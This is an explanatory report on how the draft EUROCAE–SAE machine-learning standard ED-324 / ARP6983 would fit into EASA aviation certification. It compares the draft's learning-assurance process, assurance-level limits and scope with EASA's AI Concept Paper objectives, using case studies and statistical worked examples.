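# EASA and the EUROCAE–SAE standard for machine learning in aviation (ED-324 / ARP6983)

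## How an industry standard becomes part of aviation certification

ED-324 / ARP6983 is a draft standard for aviation systems built with machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, and SAE International are drafting it together as one text with two numbers. EUROCAE prepares technical standards for aircraft and ground systems. SAE International does similar work across the vehicle and aerospace industries, and reports a network of nearly 200,000 engineers, experts and volunteers (SAE International, 2019). Neither body can make law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the EU's aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft and equipment, and it is writing its own requirements for artificial intelligence at the same time.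 The finished standard's role in European certification projects will depend on how EASA uses it.

### Rules, means of compliance, guidance and standards

Four kinds of document bear on how a company shows that its equipment is safe, and they carry very different weight.

| Document | Who issues it | Binding? | What it does for an applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implementing rule | European Commission, as an EU regulation | Yes, in its entirety | Sets what the applicant must achieve |
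| Acceptable means of compliance (AMC) | EASA | No | Describes one way to meet a rule; following it brings a presumption of compliance |
| Guidance material | EASA | No | Explains a rule or an AMC, often with examples |
| Voluntary standard | An industry committee | No | Nothing in law, until an authority recognises it |

The top three rows follow EASA's *FAQ n.19117*, a page on the legal status of the agency's documents. The page does not list industry standards.

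The presumption of compliance gives applicants a reason to follow an AMC, even though it is optional. An applicant who does what the AMC describes need not argue that the method is good enough. An applicant may propose another method, but EASA then expects evidence that it meets the intent of the rule, which takes time to prepare and argue.

For aircraft design, EASA also publishes certification specifications, such as CS-25 for large aeroplanes. These become binding on an applicant once they are part of the agreed certification basis, the list of requirements for that one product. When a design has a novel feature that the specifications do not adequately cover, such as machine learning, EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* requires the agency to write special conditions that secure an equivalent level of safety. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that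 the agency was already using special conditions to apply its early AI guidance to certification projects.

### The precedent: ED-12C / DO-178C

Airborne software has been through the whole process. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* calls the software standard ED-12C / DO-178C "the classic example" of a jointly written standard that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept. The paper is by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

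An international committee wrote the text. RTCA, a US standards body, dated its edition 13 December 2011, and EUROCAE dated the equivalent European edition 1 January 2012. At that point the text had no regulatory standing as a means of compliance. EASA set the terms of a rulemaking task in July 2012 and then consulted on a proposal. In September 2013 it issued *Amendment 10 to AMC-20* (2013), which added the new standard to its general means of compliance. European recognition came about twenty months after publication, for the third revision of a standard that the industry already knew well.

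Both authorities reissued their recognition in 2017, in separate documents with closely matching text. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) both describe the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues write of "the definitive means of compliance", which is stronger than either authority's wording, though probably close to how companies behave. The FAA adds that its circular is not a regulation, so an applicant can decline the standard, but anyone who uses the method must follow it in all applicable respects.

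The applicant commits to meeting a set of objectives. Each objective is a result the developer must show, and it comes with activities that would achieve it and a description of the evidence. One objective might be that every piece of source code traces back to a requirement.

Recognition also left EASA free to add to the committee's text. The agency wrote its own passages on software that crews or mechanics load in the field, requesting protection against corrupted or partial loading. It also tightened one point in a supplement on model-based development by requiring applicants who want to replace review with simulation to justify this in detail for each objective. An authority can therefore accept most of a standard and supply the rest itself. EASA could do the same with the machine-learning standard, whose scope may be narrower than the agency's requirements.

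### Assurance levels

The objectives that apply to a piece of software depend on how rigorously it must be developed. The system safety process sets that rigour largely by how severe the outcome would be if a function failed. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes the scale for aircraft, on which severity runs from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic" and the corresponding development assurance levels from E to A. The architecture also matters, since a backup can reduce the effect of a failure. For individual hardware or software items on board, the level is usually called IDAL. Air traffic systems have their own scales, SWAL and AL.

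Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, for example, suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a heavier conventional algorithm. The pilot can ignore a poor suggestion. The function is level D, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins chose it as a trial for that reason. A flight-control function whose failure could destroy the aircraft would be level A. The level affects paperwork as well as testing. At level D, for instance, EASA does not count the source code as part of the type design, the approved definition of the product.

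### Why machine learning does not fit

All of this assumes that somebody has written requirements for the software and that somebody else can check the code against them. With machine learning, the first difficulty is writing the requirements. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) gives the example of pedestrian detection. Nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so the developer collects images, and the data set partly serves as the specification. Delseny and colleagues point out that the existing standards contain no objectives for collecting, cleaning or labelling data, or for training a model.

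Trained neural networks also lack the traceability of conventional software, in which an auditor can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves. A network consists largely of weights, numbers adjusted during training, and a single weight cannot be traced to a requirement in this way. Engineers can state what the network as a whole should do and test whether it does it, but they cannot link the requirement to the detailed design.

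Structural coverage measures how much of the code a set of tests has run. In ordinary software, a branch that no test reaches indicates either a missing test or code that no requirement called for. A neural network is mostly one long run of multiplications and additions, and every input passes through all of it, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. The measure would therefore not distinguish a well-trained network from a useless one.

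Developers train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on small avionics hardware. The conversion can slightly change how the model behaves.

A machine-learning model with fixed weights can be deterministic, in that the same input always gives the same output, but engineers struggle to predict its output for an input that nobody has tried. EASA later made this distinction, whereas EUROCAE's *New working group* (2019) describes AI systems as non-deterministic. EASA's description seems better, and it changes the remedy. The developer has to show that performance on test data carries over to data the model has not seen, and repeating the same test more often would not help.

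Certification is still possible without a new standard. Collins and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance for the cruise-level network through an issue paper, the FAA's procedure for settling novel questions in a single project, and EASA can use special conditions. But the Collins network had an advisory function at level D, and case-by-case agreement requires applicants and authorities to negotiate what counts as evidence. A shared standard would settle much of this beforehand in both Europe and the United States.

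### The joint committee and its two reports

On 19 June 2019, EUROCAE announced Working Group 114 (WG-114) and SAE announced Committee G-34, both on artificial intelligence. The two groups work as one committee. They held their first joint plenary in March 2020, according to *AI in aviation* (Olivio, 2024), an article by the committee's vice chair, who is an AI researcher at the aircraft maker Embraer.

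Gabreau and colleagues counted more than 500 engineers in the working group by February 2021. They list participants from makers of aircraft, engines and drones, as well as airlines, NASA, the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, and the aviation authorities of the EU, the United States, Canada and Brazil. The working core is smaller. SAE Update (2024) reported that about 40 people attended the December 2023 plenary in person and more than 100 online. The two WG-114 co-chairs came from Airbus and Thales in 2021, and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists one chair from each. The companies writing the standard are in large part the ones that will have to follow it. They know the engineering but also have a stake in what compliance costs, so the authorities' decision on whether to recognise the standard is a real check.

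In its 2023 roadmap, EASA wrote that it "actively participates" in the joint committee, while it only monitors the broader AI standards work at ISO/IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. It said it aims to keep its guidance consistent with the standards "as far as practicable", including by sharing concepts and terms. EASA has already adapted its definition of a data set from the committee's first report. A diagram in the roadmap shows the future structure, with EU regulations at the top, EASA's AMC below them and the committee's standards at the bottom. SAE Update, which presents the committee's view, goes further than EASA and reports robust backing for the draft from the regulators, whom it calls "authority liaisons". But taking part does not oblige EASA to recognise the resulting standard.

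That first report is the Statement of Concerns, which EUROCAE numbers ER-022 and SAE numbers AIR6988. EUROCAE had wanted it within six months of the group's creation. EUROCAE now dates it to 31 December 2020, while SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is dated 30 April 2021. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give the April date for both ER-022 and AIR6988.

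The committee reached its conclusion through a 61-page gap analysis, which assessed whether a typical machine-learning project was compatible with existing standards for airborne and ground systems, software and hardware. It also worked through use cases from aircraft systems and air traffic management. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the outcome as showing that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. Besides the difficulties with requirements and traceability, the committee worried about gaps in training data that lead to unintended behaviour, and about connecting a component with statistical performance figures to conventional systems that require definite ones. The finding leaves the older standards in force, and the committee went on to frame ED-324 / ARP6983 as a way to fill the gap between them.

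The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research cooperative, published similar concerns in May 2020, as did a white paper by Delseny and colleagues, written with experts from the car and rail industries, in March 2021. These views are not fully independent, because some of the same people were involved in more than one group. For example, Christophe Gabreau of Airbus contributed to the 2021 white paper while co-chairing WG-114. However, the coverage and traceability problems follow from how neural networks work, regardless of how many independent groups report them.

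The committee's second report, the taxonomy (ER-027 / AIR6987), came out on 12 December 2024, although the committee's 2021 roadmap had planned it for 2021. It classifies the AI techniques that might appear in aeronautical products, focusing on supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples labelled with the right answer. EUROCAE (2024) presented it as a common language for industry and authorities. It runs to 25 pages, and SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) states that it offers no guidance, objectives or safety considerations, so a developer cannot meaningfully comply with it.

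By early 2021, the committee had a method for writing the objectives, which Gabreau and colleagues described in their slides. A subgroup would lay out a generic machine-learning development process, list the ways an error could enter at each step, and work out the worst credible effect of each error on the trained model. The subgroup would write an objective to prevent or catch an error only if that effect could harm safety, and would grade each objective by assurance level.

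## What the draft standard asks of a developer

The most direct public account of ED-324 / ARP6983 is a set of slides that SAE International and EUROCAE presented at an FAA meeting in August 2025. The slides describe Draft 7, with a warning that the content may change. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification* reported that the committee had finalised this draft at a plenary and released it for open consultation. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) stated that non-members could read it after registering.

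No published standard has replaced the consultation draft. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, but its title had changed from a process standard for products "implementing AI" to "considerations" for systems "implemented with Machine Learning". The new title fits the contents better.

The fullest later description comes from Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), engineers at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, who tried to follow the consultation draft. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* describes how they applied it to a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight during takeoff. Other teams may read the draft differently.

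### The machine-learning constituent

The draft's central idea is learning assurance, a term EASA also uses. In EASA's definition, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, it means planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that errors in a data-driven learning process "have been identified and corrected". The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also perform well on data it has not seen (generalisation) and cope with noisy or unusual inputs (robustness). Learning assurance covers the data and the training, which the older standards leave out.

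The draft applies learning assurance to the ML constituent, which the committee defines as a "defined and bounded set" of one or more ML models and the data processing needed to run them. The constituent may be implemented in hardware, software or both, and developers treat it as "a single entity for assurance purposes". Conventional system engineering applies at the levels above it.

A constituent can relate in two ways to items, the individual pieces of hardware or software that developers assure separately:

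- In category 1, the constituent is a container of items. One software item might prepare the data while another runs the model.
- In category 2, the constituent is part of a single item, which also holds conventional code.

An interim draft from 2024 defined the constituent as a set of hardware or software items that implement ML. That definition covers a constituent made up of whole items but not one that is only part of an item, so the later definition seems to have been broadened to include category 2.

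*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a camera-based system that illustrates the boundary. The system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the scene, and software prepares the images for a neural network, which looks for a sign in each one. The system then takes a simple vote over 12 images to decide whether a sign is there. If it is, the system's controller alerts the crew through the flight warning system.

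| Part | Inside the constituent? | What the developer follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | No | Existing system and hardware standards |
| Image preparation | Yes | The draft, then the existing software or hardware standard |
| Trained sign detector | Yes | The draft, then the existing software or hardware standard |
| Vote over 12 images | Yes, in Pai's version | The draft, then the existing software or hardware standard |
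| Braking controller and flight warning system | No | Existing system, software and hardware standards |

Whether the vote belongs in the constituent is debatable. An earlier study of the same system assigned it to the braking controller, but Pai moved it into the constituent because it is so closely tied to sign detection. Under the committee's definition, one could argue that the network works without the vote. The choice determines whether the constituent's performance requirement applies to single images or confirmed signs.

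### From a safety target to a model requirement

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The draft joins two Vs into a W. The design V covers the constituent's requirements, the data, the training and the checks on the trained model. The implementation V covers putting that model on the target hardware and verifying it there.

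System and safety work comes first and is largely unchanged. A team still does a functional hazard assessment, which lists how a function could fail and how severe each failure would be. As with conventional software, the severity determines which objectives the team must meet and what evidence it must provide.

The difficult step is turning a safety target into a target that a data scientist can train a model to meet. Standards for conventional software offer little help because they deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous process. The committee takes a performance-based approach to ML and describes safety in its slides as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Pai worked through one way of setting such a threshold. The work fed into the committee's discussions, but the method is Pai's own and not text from the standard. The committee plans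 a separate report on use cases.

Pai starts from a failure condition of minor severity, with an allowed probability of one in a thousand per flight hour. A fault tree splits that allowance among the possible causes and assigns 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed detections. Because there are two signs per flight on average, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The number of images in the vote follows from the taxi speed, the braking performance, the pilot's reaction time and the distance at which the system must see the sign. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails when the network misses 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then:

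P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the safety target when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that value, the network misses a sign in one image out of ten, and the calculated probability that the system misses the sign is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000.

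The test set must then be large enough to distinguish 0.1 from 0.124. Pai allows an error of 0.012, half the gap, and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, requires at least 26,393 independent samples for this. The bound is pessimistic, and Pai notes that other methods could give a smaller number.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that misses in different images are independent. Consecutive video frames look alike, so a network that misses a sign in one frame, perhaps because of glare, will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects the sign in all 12 images or in none, so a 10% miss rate per image means a 10% chance of missing the sign, which is 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements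 but not for verifying them.

That seems right only if the team also tests the 2 × 10⁻⁴ requirement directly, on realistic sequences. By ordinary statistics, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets it takes about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure. The committee equates safety with performance, which needs a qualification because an average error rate can look good while the errors cluster in the same dangerous situation. Pai's figures also leave out false alarms, and Pai says this makes them too optimistic.

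### Requirements, data and training

The constituent's requirements include its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it must work. For the helicopter weight estimator, Valot and colleagues defined this domain by limits on 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, which the model receives as a sequence of 25 time steps. No known formula links these inputs to weight, so the team set statistical requirements instead of specifying the right output for each input. The mean error had to stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, and the model had to explain more than 80% of the variation in weight. Other requirements limited the effect of tiny input changes and ruled out numerical overflow.

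Data management comes next. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) followed parts of an interim version of the standard while developing a ground-based system to spot intruding drones. They first described the operating conditions in everyday terms, such as drones between 0.5 and 1 metre across, in town or countryside, from 6 am to 10 pm. They then translated these into properties the images should have. For example, drones should appear evenly across the frame, because an intruder can enter from any side.

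Their data did not meet that requirement. About 70% of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre of the image, so a network might have learned to detect drones there and missed those at the edges. The team cropped and recombined images until the objects were evenly spread across the frame, and the full set of changes more than tripled the data set. A conventional code review would not have found this problem, because no line of code was wrong. Moving drones around the frame could not, however, add types of drone that the original images lacked.

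The description of operating conditions can also restrict where a product is used. Distant aeroplanes and helicopters look much like drones, so Belcaid and colleagues treated them as rare exceptions and suggested keeping the system away from airports. That is a reasonable way to handle a known weakness, provided the people who install the system are told about the restriction.

Model design covers choosing an architecture, training it and optimising it. Belcaid and colleagues compared two kinds of detector with similar accuracy and rejected one because it was too slow for their 50-millisecond limit. This stage produces the ML model description, which records the model's structure and trained parameters in enough detail for someone else to implement it.

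The draft standard uses "validation" and "verification" in their aviation senses. Validation confirms that the constituent's requirements and architecture are correct and complete. Verification confirms that the data sets, the data processing and the trained model meet those requirements. Data scientists use "validation" to mean checking a model on held-out data while they are still adjusting it, so they and aviation engineers can easily misunderstand each other.

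On test data, the weight estimator's mean error was 1.9% of maximum takeoff weight, and the estimator explained 84.9% of the variation. Valot and colleagues resampled the errors 10,000 times to see how much these figures depended on the particular test samples. With 99% confidence, the mean error stayed below 2% and the explained variation above 82.8%. Resampling measures how much the results vary with the choice of samples from the recorded flights. It would not reveal a flight condition missing from all of those flights, so the draft's work on the operating domain and the data has to come first.

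### Implementation on the aircraft

In the implementation V, developers use existing standards: ED-12C / DO-178C for airborne software and ED-80 / DO-254 for airborne electronic hardware. Air traffic systems have their own software standards. Valot and colleagues call the link between the constituent's requirements and the high-level requirements of conventional software "a tricky question", and they treated the two as the same. They also stored the network's weights in a separate data file so that they could retrain the model without revisiting the evidence for the code.

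The team then has to show that the deployed model still behaves like the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that engineers cannot verify this on individual items and must assess it after integration. When a constituent contains several items, there may be no single item that produces the complete result, so each can pass its own tests while the combination behaves differently from the trained model. Even for a single program, the result depends on the compiler and the processor as well as the source code.

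Valot and colleagues required the deployed weight estimator to match the trained model bit for bit, and tried nine combinations of processor, compiler settings and number format. Eight matched. The ninth failed because the compiler had used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, rounding once where the trained model rounded twice. The same compiler and processor produced a match once the engineers switched on strict arithmetic.

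A developer can also let the deployed model differ from the trained one, provided it still meets its requirements. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) calculated how large that difference could be. An earlier version of the weight estimator explained 84.1% of the variation, and the required minimum was 83%. That margin allowed the deployed model's outputs to differ from the trained model's by up to 0.008 on the model's own scale.

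| Number format | Largest difference observed | Within 0.008? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

The integer results come from a server rather than avionics hardware. With this method, a team benefits from training a model that comfortably exceeds its requirements, because a model that barely meets them has no margin for rounding and must be copied exactly.

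Larger networks make this stage harder. Belcaid and colleagues could trace their drone detector's code for an ordinary processor back to the model, but that code ran too slowly. A version for a graphics processor was fast enough but relied on an Nvidia library whose source code they could not inspect. They replaced the library's matrix multiplication with their own, which was slower but met the time limit. They still could not trace the implementation into Nvidia's drivers and hardware. They describe their process as partial and left independent monitoring and the detection of out-of-domain conditions for later work.

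### The limits of the first issue

The standard's first issue covers only supervised learning, and training must finish before the system enters service. The committee says it excluded online learning to limit risk. A model that kept learning in flight would gradually diverge from the version the developer tested.

The restriction also affects safety features. The weight estimator's designers wanted a second model to flag inputs unlike the training data. That model learns without labels, which puts it outside the draft's scope, so the team left it out of the constituent. The draft does cover simpler rules that reject inputs outside the permitted ranges. A developer who wants to use the more capable second model has to justify it some other way.

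The first issue also has a ceiling of IDAL C for airborne items and AL 3 or SWAL 2 for air traffic systems. If the hazard assessment calls for a higher level, the developer cannot use the standard. Valot and colleagues (2025) equate this ceiling with "major" and "minor" failure conditions, which leaves out functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee presents the ceiling as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee's members have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

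The draft standard also excludes human factors and information security. The committee gave these to two subgroups, and in August 2025 the security group was still writing its charter. EUROCAE now lists separate reports on both subjects, along with one on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard. Judging by their titles, these reports will assess concerns and gaps, as the committee's first report did, and will not set objectives. A developer whose system advises a pilot or controller will therefore need requirements from another source for how that person understands the advice and when they should reject it.

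## Where EASA's objectives and the draft agree and differ

EASA's Concept Paper, a non-binding document, already gives guidance on much of what the draft standard leaves out. Its first issue, in December 2021, covered machine learning that assists people. Issue 02, published in March 2024, set numbered objectives for applicants. Some come with an "anticipated" means of compliance, an early indication of the evidence EASA expects to accept. EASA planned to complete these means of compliance using research, certification projects and industry standards, such as the joint committee's work. ED-324 / ARP6983 could therefore supply methods for meeting EASA's objectives, at least where the two documents cover the same ground.

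### EASA's framework

EASA groups its objectives into four building blocks:

- Trustworthiness analysis describes the system and its users, then assesses safety, information security and ethics.
- AI assurance covers learning assurance, explanations for engineers and investigators, and data recording.
- Human factors for AI covers what pilots, controllers and other end users need in order to work with the system.
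- AI safety risk mitigation deals with the risk that remains because nobody can fully open the "AI black box".

Every applicant must complete the trustworthiness analysis in full. The depth of the other three blocks depends on how critical the application is and how much authority it has.

The applicant first lists everyone who will interact with the system, their responsibilities and expertise, and the tasks they will carry out with it (objectives CO-01 and CO-02). Under CO-04, the applicant writes a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system and in what conditions, including when it performs badly. The developer later refines those conditions into the model's operational design domain, which determines what data to collect. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats these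 definitions as central to learning assurance.

EASA also sorts applications into AI Levels according to who decides and who acts. At Level 1, the system assists, and a person makes every decision and takes every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Pai's taxi system, which warns pilots about "No Entry" signs, would be Level 1 because the crew do the braking. It would be Level 2 if it braked automatically and the crew could override it.

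Level 2 has two forms. In cooperation (2A), the designers fix the division of tasks beforehand. In collaboration (2B), the person and the system pursue a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they go. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the system manages speed while the pilot handles attitude and trim. At Level 3, the system has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or nobody involved. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

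By contrast, SAE International and EUROCAE grade the draft's objectives by the effect on safety. An advisory function and an automatic one can both be level D, so they would probably have the same development objectives under the draft, but EASA would expect more evidence about human oversight for the automatic one.

### The 2025 proposal and Issue 03

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 as the first proposal under RMT.0742, its rulemaking task on AI trustworthiness. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. The main change from Issue 02 is in status, from exploratory guidance to proposed regulatory material.

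In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA described its proposal as a common framework for all aviation sectors. A second proposal will connect the framework to existing aviation rules. EASA kept two of its earlier restrictions. It will initially limit how critical an AI system can be, and it will not permit a system to keep learning in operation. Developers can update a model only by retraining it offline and putting the new version through a controlled change process.

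EASA also told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records. These duties continue after the developer delivers the product. A development assurance standard can help a company prepare for them, but an operator has to do much of the work.

EASA has also reorganised the ethics objectives. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides inviting comments on the proposal, showed eight of them, on subjects such as privacy, unfair bias, environmental impact and the loss of human skills. EASA was keeping some unchanged and moving others. For instance, it moved over-reliance on the system to human factors and part of the material on interaction with AI to explainability. Waller also linked the assessment to the AI Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and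 human oversight, so some of the ethics objectives support legal requirements that a developer would have to address anyway.

EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026. It extended the guidance to Level 3, and to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In symbolic AI, a program reasons from explicit facts and rules. EASA took comments until 12 August, and its download page still labels the issue "Proposed". In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0, for systems that process information in the background without direct contact with an end user or any link to a decision.

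### Common ground

The draft and EASA's guidance share most of their central terms, including "learning assurance" and "ML constituent". Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft's W-shaped process as similar to EASA's, and both texts require the developer to finish training before approval. A company could therefore use one development process for both, without changing the terms in most of its documents.

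EASA and the committee have defined "constituent" slightly differently. In Issue 02, EASA defined it as a collection of whole hardware or software items, including the necessary pre- and post-processing. The committee's August 2025 definition also allows a constituent to be part of a single item. A small network inside a larger conventional program would not fit neatly under EASA's definition. EASA may since have removed this difference. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes a constituent that can contain part of a component or a whole group of components.

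EASA's mention of post-processing also supports Pai's decision to put the 12-image vote inside the constituent, more clearly than the committee's wording does.

### Data quality and the deployed model

Comparing individual objectives better shows how far EASA and the draft agree. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise DM-07 and DM-08, the applicant defines data quality requirements, such as completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, and verifies the data against them. A developer could meet both objectives with a written specification for the data set, checks of a sample of labels, and statistics showing how well the data cover the operating conditions.

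The draft's data management and verification processes include a close equivalent to EASA's objectives DM-07 and DM-08. The drone-detection team's record of how it measured and corrected drone positions in its images would help with both objectives, although EASA could still ask for other properties or stricter thresholds.

Under LM-06, the applicant documents each change made to the trained model for deployment, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, and shows that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. Suitable evidence would include a comparison of the two versions' outputs on the same inputs. The draft similarly requires developers to preserve the trained model's performance when they implement it on the target system.

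EASA's objectives and the draft could still differ in how much change they allow. An authority could accept a margin like the helicopter weight team's as evidence of no harmful degradation, or object to any measurable loss.

### LM-04 and generalisation bounds

LM-04 is harder to meet and to match with the draft. It calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are numerical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to measure its performance.

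The simplest bound uses a test set that the developer has kept apart from training. If it contains n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

|true error rate − measured error rate| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If δ is one in a thousand, a test set of 1,000 examples leaves a margin of about 6.2 percentage points. With 100,000 examples, the margin falls to about 0.6 points. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data, which becomes expensive when each example requires a flight.

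A bound that relies on the training data is more difficult because the developer has chosen the model to fit those very examples. The bound must then hold for every model that training could have produced. In its simplest form, the formula becomes:

√((ln M + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2n)

M is the number of possible models. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With 100,000 training examples, the formula gives a margin of more than 10. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound puts no useful limit on the network's error. Researchers have developed tighter measures of a model's complexity, but the calculation shows why a theoretical guarantee is difficult to obtain for even a modest network.

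Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive tests on varied data with theoretical analysis, such as complexity measures or robustness guarantees. EASA's research project on machine-learning approval, MLEAP, investigated practical methods. In Issue 02, EASA said the anticipated evidence for some objectives was less mature for unsupervised learning, in which a model trains on unlabelled data, and gave LM-04's bounds as an example. Partly for that reason, it set a lower assurance ceiling for unsupervised learning.

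All these formulas also assume that the examples come from the same conditions the system will operate in, so a very narrow margin can give false confidence if the operating domain or the data are wrong.

Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the two frameworks in detail but describe no counterpart to LM-04 in the draft. Their account of the committee's learning assurance concept mentions required performance and the correction of errors, while EASA's definition adds "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". This difference may come only from how they summarised the concept. The weight estimator's team, which followed the draft, calculated 99% confidence limits for its test results. Those limits are relevant evidence, but they do not show that the standard requires a bound or that EASA would accept this one. Until the committee publishes the text, it is unclear whether the draft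 contains an equivalent objective.

### Gaps, deferrals and conflicts

Some differences are gaps, where the draft appears to have nothing that matches EASA's material. Others are deferrals, where the committee plans a later document. EASA and the draft conflict only where they set incompatible conditions. In the table, EASA's column is based on Issue 02 unless it mentions Issue 03, and the draft's column is based on the committee's slides and EUROCAE's list of planned reports.

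| Topic | EASA | Draft standard | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainability | Explanations for engineers and for end users | End users fall under human factors; objectives for engineers not public | Deferral for end users; unknown for engineers |
| Data recording | For safety monitoring and investigations | Not public | Unknown, possibly a gap |
| Human factors | A full building block | Out of scope | Deferral |
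| Ethics | Assessment for every application | No planned report | Apparent gap |
| Information security | Assessment for every application | Out of scope | Deferral |
| Learning techniques | Supervised and unsupervised; Issue 03 proposes reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Supervised only | Deferral for reinforcement learning; gap for the others |
| Aviation domains | Aircraft, air traffic, maintenance, training, aerodromes, environmental protection | Aircraft and air traffic | Gap |
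| Highest level, supervised learning | IDAL C, SWAL 3, AL 4 | IDAL C, SWAL 2, AL 3 | Match for aircraft; conflict for air traffic |

EASA and the draft set the same limits for airborne systems but different ones for air traffic systems, where a lower SWAL or AL number means a more demanding level. EASA stated in Issue 02 that it would initially accept only supervised applications without items at SWAL 1 or 2, or at AL 1, 2 or 3. The draft permits SWAL 2 and AL 3. A supplier could therefore follow the draft for a SWAL 2 tool and find that EASA's guidance excludes it. A SWAL 3 tool could satisfy both. Either set of limits could change before the final texts appear.

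In Issue 02, EASA added a restriction against lowering the assurance level of items inside the constituent, which engineers might otherwise do where a backup exists. According to mefby, Issue 03 would allow a one-level reduction for systems with a demonstrated net safety benefit, within firm limits. That would relax the restriction substantially, but the proposal is not final.

EASA's guidance covers more learning techniques than the draft, but EASA would initially accept unsupervised learning only at low assurance levels (IDAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5). The helicopter team's proposed monitor for unfamiliar inputs could therefore fall within EASA's guidance at level D but outside the draft's scope.

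The draft is for aircraft and air traffic equipment, while EASA also covers other groups of users. EASA's examples in Issue 02 include software that looks for damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts and systems that detect debris on runways. Its terms of reference for RMT.0742 also list rules on aircrew, air traffic controller licensing and aerodromes. A maintenance company could borrow the draft's methods for data and training, but would need to justify using them outside the draft's scope.

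That company might not need to qualify its software. EASA suggested in its September paper that a tool may not require qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an inspector relied on the X-ray software without checking the images, EASA would expect evidence in proportion to the risk.

### The committee's planned reports

EUROCAE lists ER-43, a report on human factors concerns, for the end of 2026. The responsible subgroup plans to select use cases, identify concerns about how people work with AI, and analyse what assurance would address them. In its slides, the subgroup also promises "guidance to develop AI that address end-users needs", which goes further than the report's title. EASA's existing material is broader than a list of concerns, covering operational explainability, human-AI teaming, interface style, and the management of errors and failures.

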